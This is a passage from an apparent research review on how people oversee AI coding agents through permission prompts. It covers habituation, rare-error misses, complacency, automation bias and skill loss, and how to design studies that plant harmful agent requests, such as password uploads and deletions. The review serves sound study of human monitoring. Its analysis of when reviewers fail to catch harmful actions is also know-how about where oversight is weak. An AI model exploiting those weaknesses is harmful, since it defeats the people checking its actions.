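Changing how the prompt looks is the most informative of these conditions, because the others could help for reasons unrelated to habituation. Ten minutes of different work would also relieve boredom, and a slower pace gives people more time to read and recover between prompts. The researchers should record false refusals and response times in every condition. If testers are habituated, they should answer faster as the prompts repeat and slow down when the look changes.

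### How often an agent asks

Animal research suggests that frequent approval requests worsen habituation. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* lists standard criteria for habituation, including that it is faster and deeper when a stimulus comes more often and that recovery is slower after very many repetitions. An agent that asks for approval every 36 seconds should therefore lose its reviewer's attention sooner than one that asks every five minutes.

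Evidence from people is less clear. In *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) gave people a browser extension that randomly varied the design of cookie notices as they browsed. Their preliminary results include no evidence that frequent pop-ups increased choice fatigue, which gives some reason to doubt a simple link between frequency and worse decisions. However, most people have already seen many cookie notices, and accepting cookies is a matter of preference, so the study had no planted errors for participants to miss.

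*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared two schedules for confirming an agent's work. The 48 participants supervised agents on multi-step tasks and repaired their mistakes. In one condition, the agent asked for confirmation only at the end. In the other, it also paused for confirmation at intermediate points, selected using a mathematical model to minimise the expected total time, including checks and work redone after errors. Participants finished 13.5% faster with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

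This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks can save time compared with one check at the end. But the study mainly measured speed and preference, so it can't show which schedule helps people catch more harmful actions. It also didn't test anything like 200 prompts in two hours. In an earlier interview for the same project, one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

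Company logs can't easily show whether frequent approval requests cause habituation, because users choose how often an agent asks them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. The people who still see many prompts may be unusually careful, or may never have looked at the settings. Researchers therefore need to assign the frequency of requests at random.

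Researchers who vary the frequency of approval requests also have to decide what else may change with it. In a two-hour session with 200 requests, four of them harmful, cutting the total to 50 while keeping the four harmful ones makes harmful requests four times as common, which could improve detection by itself. Spreading the same 200 requests over four hours keeps that share constant but gives reviewers longer to tire. Bundling the 200 commands into 50 prompts of four keeps the session at two hours, but prompts containing a harmful command could again be four times as common, and each prompt takes longer to read. No single comparison isolates frequency, so a convincing study would use at least two of these methods and check whether their results agree.

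The outcome measure should include harmful actions that never reached the reviewer. Suppose an agent asks a developer to approve all 200 of its actions, four of which are harmful, and the developer catches two of the four. If the agent instead asks about only 50 actions, including three of the harmful ones, and the developer catches 75% of those, the developer stops 2.25 harmful actions on average. The catch rate rises by 50%, but the number of harmful actions stopped rises by only 12.5%, because one went ahead without a prompt.

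## Rare errors and how many to plant

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. This complicates any study of reviewers, because every error researchers plant makes errors less rare.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people who keep correctly answering "no target" give up sooner and sooner, until they spend less time searching than it usually takes to find a target.

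Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with pictures of everyday objects, some of which included a tool. Ten young adults missed 10% of the tools when one in 2 pictures had one, 19% when one in 10 did, and 31% when one in 50 did. Half the participants did the rare-tool searches first and half did them last. The order made no systematic difference, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the higher miss rates.

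Another ten people could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 10% of the rarest tools. They would have missed 27% without their corrections, so they had often noticed the tool just after answering. A developer who presses Enter and then realises what the command does has made the same kind of mistake. Researchers could count such mistakes separately by adding an undo button. However, people watching traffic videos still missed more hazards when hazards were rare, even though they could change their answers.

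Reviewers may also miss rare errors because their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

### Rare cancers and rarer weapons

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and so have little reason to answer too fast. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a hospital in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case.

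The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12%. They also raised more false alarms in the laboratory (27% against 20%), although chance could explain that difference. The comparison is confounded because the radiologists knew they were in an experiment the second time. Evans and colleagues reasonably reply that motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real. The confound was unavoidable, since radiologists would have noticed at once if even 10% of their patients had cancer.

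How often each kind of target appears also matters. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of searches in a smartphone game where players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the developer's session, 2% of requests are harmful, but only 0.5% would upload a password file. Such requests could be even rarer in ordinary work.

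Rarity can also make people flag too much instead of too little. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts missed targets with a tendency to widen the definition of a target as clear examples disappear. A reviewer who hasn't seen a dangerous command for an hour might start refusing harmless ones that look slightly odd. These findings come mostly from people searching pictures, so the size of the effect for people reading commands is uncertain.

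### Artificial threats in real luggage

Airports have planted errors in real work for decades, using software called threat image projection that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require it. It makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback, and provides employers with a catch rate for each person. In the United States, managers check the results monthly and retrain any screener who falls below a secret target, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, the congressional audit office.

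Some evidence suggests that encountering more threats helps screeners detect them. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth set contained many threats. They did better on that set and stayed better on the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice may account for part of the improvement, since they had already examined four sets by the time they reached the fifth.

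Inserted threats don't always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 inserted threats from a European airport. After correcting for how they sampled the images, they found that 34% looked wrong in some way, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. This was true of 65% of threats inserted among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those inserted into bags. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of inserted threats, but they could have caught some by recognising them as fake. A reviewer could likewise recognise a planted command as fake if it refers to a folder the project doesn't have or is unrelated to what the agent was doing.

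A high catch rate for planted errors is therefore weak evidence that people catch real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different test than the 88% catch rate, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much easier fakes are to spot.

Even months of planted threats may be a poor measure of one person's skill. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 screeners who saw one inserted threat for every 50 bags, the same 2% as in the developer's session. If the catch rate measured a stable skill, each screener's rate on even days should have matched their rate on odd days. After seven months, the correlation between the two was only 0.33, probably because nearly all the screeners caught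 nearly all the threats.

A second group of 74 screeners was tested with harder threats, and the correlation was 0.70 after a single month. One in 30 of their bags was a test, but half the test bags were harmless, so threats were slightly rarer than in the first group. The harmless test bags also let the researchers measure false alarms. Each threat always appeared in the same bag, which kept its difficulty constant. Planting errors of moderate, known difficulty may therefore be more useful than planting many easy ones.

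### Feedback and majority votes

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who label medical images that companies use to train AI. On a platform where users compete for small prizes, 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous. For one-third of the pictures, participants then learned the right answer. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback pictures for some participants and 50% for others, assigned at random. The other two-thirds came without feedback, and 20% of them showed blasts for all participants.

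When 20% of the feedback pictures showed blasts, participants missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in the pictures without feedback and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the other cells. With balanced feedback, they missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, as one would expect from a shift in criterion. But balanced feedback also raised the share of blasts among all the pictures from 20% to 30%, so participants' answers could have changed because of the feedback itself or simply because they saw more blasts.

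Having several people review each item and taking the majority answer can make the problem worse. Epping and colleagues examined this using an earlier laboratory experiment in which students classified similar pictures. When 10% of the pictures showed blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts, and the miss rate was even higher for the majority answer of three, five or seven students.

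Suppose each of three reviewers has the same chance p of catching an error, and they decide independently. All three catch it with probability p³. There are three ways for exactly two to catch it, each with probability p²(1−p). The majority is therefore right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1−p)

If p is 80%, the majority catches 90% of errors. But the students' p was 48.9%, so a majority would catch 48.4%. The difference between the majority's catch rate and p is p(1−p)(2p−1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A majority vote amplifies the more common response, and the students tended to miss the blast.

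A company could instead block a request if any one of three reviewers refuses it. With the same p, this rule would catch 87% of harmful requests. But if each reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests, the three together would block almost 9% of them. Both calculations are optimistic because real reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

### What planted errors do to reviewers

Researchers want to plant many errors because each one provides another measurement. But if errors become common, the study no longer measures how people respond to rare ones. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes an experiment in which people watched simulated security cameras for two hours, as long as the developer's session. They missed about 45% of threats when there were two, and 25% when there were 25. A researcher who planted 25 threats to measure the catch rate more precisely would have underestimated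 how often people miss rare ones.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find the ordinary ones. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of displays contained one. In some blocks, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T, into 250 ordinary ones. After each extra display, they showed students where the T was. With the extra displays, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary ones, with no increase in false alarms.

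When students had to look for both T and O, planting only Ts helped them find Ts but not Os. In another experiment, students who got no feedback and couldn't tell the extra displays from the rest still got better at finding the letter that the researchers planted most often. Planting many deletion commands might therefore make developers better at noticing deletions without helping them notice leaks. But the 50 extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, so four planted errors in 200 requests would probably have a much smaller effect.

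Participants' expectations also matter. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to sort pictures of galaxies into two types. When nearly all the pictures were of one type, people made more mistakes on that type. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers. Someone who joins a study of AI safety may likewise expect dangerous requests and, when none appear, refuse harmless ones.

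Suspicion can also build during the session, as it did for one of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants. A developer who has just refused to let the agent upload passwords may check more carefully for the next hour. To limit this, the agent should respond to a refusal as it would in ordinary work, for example by proposing another way to do the task. A message saying that the request was a test would reveal what the study is testing.

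### How many people a study needs

The number of participants depends mainly on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Most aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and use a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no difference. If each person sees one planted error, the number needed in each group is approximately:

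n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] ÷ (p₁−p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true catch rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Researchers would need about 103 people per group to tell 17% from 5%, the early and late refusal rates of Anthropic's testers. They would need about 774 per group to tell 17% from 12%, or 1,548 in all, which is more than the 1,053 testers Anthropic hired. The required number grows quickly as the difference shrinks because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

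A study needs fewer people if each one sees several planted errors, but the reduction is not proportional, because a person who catches one error is more likely to catch the next. The adjustment for this is called the design effect, 1 + (m−1)r, where m is the number of planted errors per person and r is the correlation between one person's answers. With four errors and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9. Four answers from one person give about as much information as two answers from different people, so the study needs 774 × 1.9 ÷ 4, or about 368, people instead of 774.

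| Planted errors per person | Share of 200 requests | People per group, 17% against 5% | People per group, 17% against 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 103 | 774 |
| 2 | 1% | 67 | 503 |
| 4 | 2% | 49 | 368 |
| 10 | 5% | 38 | 286 |
| 20 | 10% | 34 | 259 |

Most of the reduction in sample size comes from the first few planted errors. On the harder comparison, going from one error to four reduces the number of people needed per group by 406, while going from four to 20 reduces it by only another 109 and makes errors five times as common. Even with unlimited errors per person, researchers would need about 232 people in each group. Two to four planted errors is a sensible choice for a session of 200 requests, if the correlation is about 0.3.

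That correlation is an assumption, and researchers should estimate it in a pilot study. If it were 0.1, a study would need about 252 people per group with four errors per person but only 112 with 20, so planting more would be much more tempting. The table also assumes that both groups see equally difficult errors and that the planted errors don't change each other's catch rates. If the first error puts people on guard, their later answers show how well they review when on guard, and planting more errors won't fix that.

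### Keeping errors rare without losing precision

Longer studies allow more planted errors at the same prevalence. If four of 800 requests were harmful, the prevalence would be 0.5%, but reviewing all 800 at 36 seconds each would take eight hours. Researchers could spread the reviews over four days to limit fatigue, although some people would drop out and others would talk about the study between sessions. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a study with four harmful requests would take 40 hours. Controlled experiments can therefore come close to making harmful requests as rare as they are in real use, but they seldom get there.

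Researchers could also vary the prevalence by randomly giving developers one, four or 20 harmful requests out of 200, with the same harmful request near the end for everyone. Differences in the catch rate for that request would then come from what people had seen earlier. With three or more levels, researchers could also estimate the catch rate when errors are even rarer. In the experiment with security cameras, the catch rate rose from 55% to 75% as the number of threats went from two to 25. If it changed by the same amount with every tenfold change in frequency, it would be about 37% for one threat every ten hours. Two data points are far too few to trust that figure, and the results from the luggage game suggest that detection of very rare items can be even worse.

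Near-misses, which are harmless requests that look harmful, let researchers measure false refusals more precisely without making harmful requests more common. They also make it harder to spot a planted error just because it looks unusual. However, if a study includes 16 near-misses and four harmful requests, most alarming requests will turn out to be harmless, and developers may learn to ignore the warning signs. Researchers can reduce this risk by taking near-misses from records of real agents and including them about as often as they occur there.

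An employer who wants to both train and test reviewers should use separate items for each. Epping and colleagues recommend measuring performance on items whose prevalence matches real work, and choosing a separate set for feedback. For example, reviewers could practise on many harmful requests before work, and the employer could then measure the catch rate using only the rare ones planted later. The practice might still affect that rate, so the result would describe reviewers who receive that training.

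After the session, researchers should ask participants what they thought the study was about before telling them about the planted errors. People who hear about the errors first may claim to have suspected them all along. Researchers can then ask whether any request seemed fake, which one, and when the participant noticed.

Removing everyone who guessed the purpose would bias the result, because catching a planted error is one of the main ways to guess. Suppose 20 of 100 developers catch the error, and ten of those 20 then guess that it was a test. Removing those ten lowers the catch rate from 20% to 11%. The main analysis should therefore keep everyone, and a second should exclude only people who became suspicious before they saw the planted error.

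## Complacency and automation bias

After 150 harmless requests from an agent, a developer has some reason to check the next one less closely. This is complacency only if the developer checks little, checks less than the frequency and severity of the agent's errors warrant, and does so because they trust the agent. Each of these conditions needs separate evidence, and a missed error does not establish any of them.

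### What a reviewer opens before deciding

Researchers can directly measure how much a reviewer checks by hiding information until the reviewer asks for it. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used this method with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. Students could verify the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and other readings, each visible for ten seconds.

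For each fault, the researchers listed the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis and calculated what share of them each student opened before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly, and students opened 60% of the relevant readings on average. The aid misdiagnosed the last of the 14 faults, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. During the first nine faults, the students who later ordered the wrong repair had opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who later caught the error.

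Students who checked less while the aid was right were therefore more likely to follow it when it was wrong. But 20% of those who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They may have misunderstood the readings or trusted the aid over the evidence, and click records cannot show which.

A study of permission prompts could put relevant information, such as a script's contents, behind a click and record how much participants open. Because clicking takes a little extra effort, they may open less than they would have read on an ordinary screen. The measure is therefore better for comparing groups than for estimating how much developers read at work.

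The students' checks were incomplete, averaging 60%, but this doesn't mean they should have checked more, because the researchers' list describes a complete check and doesn't address how often one is worth the time.

### How much checking is worth the time

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling an operator complacent blames the person for a missed signal. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design." An operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once, so even one who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some errors. Researchers therefore need to determine how much checking would have been best before they call anyone complacent.

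Suppose checking a request takes 30 seconds and catches 80% of the harmful ones, and each harmful request the developer approves takes an hour to repair. If 2% of requests are harmful, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.96 minutes on average, which is more than the half minute it takes. If only 0.1% are harmful, a check saves about 0.05 minutes, and checking every request would take ten times as much time as it saved. The break-even point is about 1%.

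The damage from a missed harmful request matters just as much. If a leak of customer records takes 100 hours to deal with, a check saves 4.8 minutes on average even when only 0.1% of requests are harmful. Approving without reading may therefore be sensible for a command that runs the tests but complacent for an upload, so researchers should calculate the benchmark separately for each type of request.

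Reviewers also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of not yet having found an error shrinks exponentially with time. The best checking time is then:

checking time = κ × ln(error rate ÷ threshold)

Here κ is the average time to find an error when there is one. The threshold is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. It equals κ divided by the extra loss from missing an error instead of catching it. The developer has an 80% chance of finding the harm within 30 seconds, so κ is about 19 seconds. If refusing causes no loss, the threshold is about 0.5%.

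| Harmful requests | Best checking time | Resulting catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 seconds | 74% |
| 1% | 12 seconds | 48% |
| 0.1% | None | 0% |

A low catch rate is poor evidence of complacency, because even a reviewer who does everything right would miss about half of the harmful requests when 1% of requests are harmful.

The model also estimates the time lost to too much trust. A developer who believes that 1% of requests are harmful, when 2% are, will check each one for 12 seconds instead of 25. Over 200 requests, this saves about 43 minutes of checking, which is all that timing the checks would show, but adds about 62 minutes of repair work on average, for a net loss of 19 minutes.

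People may not check this way. Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, which checked more when told that errors were common but tended to check everything or almost nothing. The model also depends on the reviewer's estimate of the error rate, and a single session provides little basis for one. If a developer thoroughly checks 200 requests and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1.5% of such requests are harmful. They would need about 580 clean checks to establish that the rate is below the 0.5% threshold. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they relaxed after an agent had performed reliably several times, which by this standard was much too soon unless errors were easy to fix.

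*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a benchmark of this kind to older data from a flight simulation. According to the model, the best pattern of monitoring did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than the model's optimum, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so something else probably caused their poor monitoring.

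### Whether trust is the reason

A reviewer may check too little because of fatigue, habituation or a deadline. To show that trust is the cause, researchers have to change how much reviewers trust the system and see whether their checking changes.

In the classic study *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work in a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants using the constant system noticed far fewer of its failures than those using the changing one.

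People have less reason to rely on a system that keeps changing, so the result fits the trust explanation. The fit is imperfect because the constant condition included automation that always performed poorly, which people had little reason to trust. Predictability may have mattered more than good performance.

Complacency also depended on whether people had other work to do. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, likewise concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A developer who writes other code between requests might therefore show much more complacency than one who only answers them. An experiment without a competing task could miss the effect.

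Another drawback of changing an agent's real reliability is that it also changes prevalence. A more reliable agent makes fewer errors, and people miss a larger share of errors when they are rare, regardless of trust. Researchers can avoid this by giving all developers the same 200 requests and varying only what they are told beforehand. Half might read that testers found one harmful request in 50, and the other half one in 1,000. If the second group opens less information and catches fewer harmful requests, their beliefs about the agent must be the reason. However, they may be acting sensibly on what they were told. The experiment would show that trust reduces checking, but researchers would still need a benchmark to show that the developers checked too little.

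Trust can also be limited to one function of a system. In the spacecraft experiment, Bahner and colleagues warned all the students that the aid might fail, but only half of them saw it fail in training, when it twice raised no alarm. The first time the aid missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice, compared with 18% of those who had seen it happen in training. By the next missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

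Seeing missed alarms did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more but did not make them monitor the system more closely between alarms. The groups in the 2008 experiment had only about a dozen students each, but in both experiments, experiencing one kind of failure did not make people guard against the other. A developer who catches a reckless deletion may likewise check later deletions carefully but still approve an upload without reading it. Dissanayake and colleagues may have found that people take more care after a visible failure, but that care could also be limited to the kind of failure they saw.

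### Errors of omission and commission

Complacency concerns how much a reviewer checks, while automation bias concerns how they reach a decision. Automation bias can lead to omission errors, in which the reviewer does nothing about a problem because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, in which the reviewer follows the system's incorrect advice.

A developer commits an error of commission by approving an upload of customer records because the agent calls it a backup. The developer commits an error of omission if an automated check lets the upload through without a prompt and the developer sees it in the activity log but assumes it must be safe. Omission errors are likely to matter more as automated checks send fewer requests to people, but an experiment made up only of approval prompts cannot detect them.

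Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 student volunteers operate a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the instruments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those without it.

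This is evidence of automation bias because the researchers also tested a group without the aid. If they had tested only people with the aid, they could not have ruled out that the missed events were simply hard to notice. Similarly, if 60% of developers approved a harmful command from an agent and 55% approved the same command from a colleague, the agent would account for only five percentage points. Most of the problem would be that developers do not recognise the danger.

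This comparison is awkward to set up for permission prompts, since a prompt appears only when an agent asks for something. Researchers could attribute the same command to a human colleague, which would test whether reviewers defer to a machine more than to a person. Or they could show the command without the agent's description and safety label, which would test how much the agent's own account sways reviewers.

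Another option is to ask each person for a judgment before they see the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, a pathology study, counts an answer as automation bias only if the person was right on their own, the AI was wrong, and the person was wrong after seeing its prediction. This excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. But people sometimes change correct answers without any advice, so such a study also needs a group that answers twice with no AI in between. Deciding first may also protect people from the bias, so this method may underestimate it in developers, who rarely form their own view of a command before the agent proposes it.

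### Effort and attitudes among 2,784 annotators

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites in its discussion of automation bias. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure labelled as AI-generated, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

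The researchers varied three things at random. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the other half. Half could earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then compared performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

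Participants who had to supply the correct value marked fewer figures as wrong, whether or not the figures were wrong. In signal detection terms, this looks like a shift in criterion. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task. The result is good evidence that people reject less when rejecting takes more work, but it isn't evidence of trust, since someone who distrusts the AI also saves effort by agreeing with it. A coding agent that requires a written reason for refusals but not approvals would probably have the same effect.

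The evidence on trust comes from a survey that 1,230 participants, less than half the sample, had completed a week earlier. Those with more favourable attitudes towards AI missed more errors and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and people who like AI may differ in ways the adjustment did not cover.

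Neither the bonus nor three wrong figures at the start had a clear effect. The result for the wrong figures seems to conflict with the spacecraft experiment, where failures in training made students more watchful. One likely reason is that the students got feedback on the faults they had missed, whereas many annotators may not have realised that the first three figures were wrong, and so had no reason to lose trust.

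Every participant saw AI suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many errors people would have made without them. Lack of knowledge seems to have been a large part of the problem. Participants caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules on what counts as a company's emissions. People who did not understand those rules would probably have got these figures wrong without AI suggestions too.

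### Military cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or under and had attended university. Participants briefly saw an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

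The researchers counted a response as automation bias when someone switched to the AI's wrong answer on one of the easier pictures, which people could have judged correctly by looking carefully. Cadets did this in 3.9% of the easier trials with AI advice, and members of the public in 9.0%. These rates are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right, where this error was impossible. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

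The groups clearly differed, but the cause is uncertain. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice pictures correctly and the public only 52%, about what guessing between two options would achieve. Someone who is guessing has little reason to ignore advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill. They suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better judgment, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their own analysis gives little support to the AI explanation, because knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The groups may also have differed because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

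Neither group changed its answers significantly more often after advice from an AI than after advice from a human analyst, so the participants may have been responding to advice in general rather than to automation. The control condition cannot show how much the advice itself mattered, because people who received no advice had no chance to change their answer.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the public responded about equally to both descriptions. The accuracy of the advice was random, so the description did not predict whether it was right, but the cadets had no way of knowing that. Their response was reasonable, and it shows that a few words about testing can change how much weight people give to advice.

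### Rejecting good advice

Studies do not always find automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four involved experts working on tasks from their own field. The count does not measure the size of the effect, and studies that find a bias may be easier to publish.

People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting automated advice that is better than their own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans overall. A developer who has just caught the agent deleting the wrong folder might similarly start refusing harmless commands. With 196 harmless requests in the session, even a small rise in the false refusal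 rate would block a good deal of work.

Algorithm aversion is as easy to mismeasure as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45% of the easier AI trials in both groups, several times the rate of automation bias. But they counted every trial in which the AI was right and the person did not switch, which appears to include people whose first answer was already right. The AI was right in roughly half of the easier trials, so 45% of them is about nine in ten of those with correct advice, and many of these people were probably agreeing with the AI. The figure is too ambiguous to show that aversion is more common than automation bias.

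### Skill that fades with disuse

A reviewer who has relied on agents for a year may also lose the ability to judge their work. Bainbridge expected this of plant operators because people retrieve knowledge from long-term memory efficiently only if they use it often, and because the knowledge that helps in unusual situations develops only through practice and feedback. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a task with an AI agent may never acquire the skill.

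Loss of skill and complacency both lower the catch rate, but a complacent developer can still review well and should do so once the AI is gone, while a developer who has lost the skill will do badly even with full attention and plenty of time. Researchers therefore have to withdraw the AI to tell the two apart. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) included a group that worked by hand and reported losses on the return to manual work separately from complacency and automation bias.

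The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspected growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

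A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, and chance alone would rarely produce it. But the study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in how many adenomas they had. Critics also pointed out that the centres did many more examinations after the AI arrived (1,382, counting those done with the AI, up from 795), and busier doctors may have found fewer adenomas. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations done with the AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before, which suggests that something other than lost skill had changed.

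Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the system to mark a growth and searched the screen less actively when it was off. This habit of attention would still harm patients, but a reminder or a few days without the AI might reverse it. The study is a reason to take loss of skill seriously, but it does not establish that the doctors lost skill.

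A stronger study of coding agents would randomly assign developers to work with or without an agent for six months. Before and after that period, all of them would review the same kinds of commands without an agent, with unlimited time and a warning that many commands were harmful. Complacency is unlikely under these conditions, so a larger drop in accuracy among developers who had used the agent would suggest lost skill. Repeating the test a week later, after some practice without the agent, would show whether the loss lasted. Few employers would let developers work without an agent for six months, so a more practical version might randomly assign agent-free weeks to different teams and test them at the end.

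## Time pressure

"Time pressure" can mean at least four things: a deadline for each item, a quota for a whole period, pay that rewards speed, or a second task that competes for attention.

### Four ways to hurry a reviewer

A deadline per item gives every request the same time limit. If each prompt closed after ten seconds, the developer with 200 requests would have plenty of time for a command that runs the tests but too little for a long setup script, and could not use time left over from one on the other. The result also depends on how the study scores unanswered requests. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), an unanswered image counted as "no threat", so running out of time on a bag with a weapon was a miss. If a coding agent treated silence as refusal, running out of time on a harmful command would count as a catch. Researchers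 should therefore report unanswered requests separately.

A quota of 100 requests an hour limits only the average time per request, so a developer can approve routine commands in two seconds and spend the time saved on a script. This works well if the developer can tell which requests need attention, but a harmful request that looks routine will get the least time. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites earlier research in which one overall time limit could harm performance more than a strict limit on each trial.

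Paying developers for speed sets no time limit, so they decide how much accuracy to give up. If they earn a fee per answer and their employer bears the loss from a leak, they profit from skipping checks even when they have plenty of time. Rewarding accuracy changes behaviour differently. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake. We cannot use such results to predict the effect of a bonus for speed.

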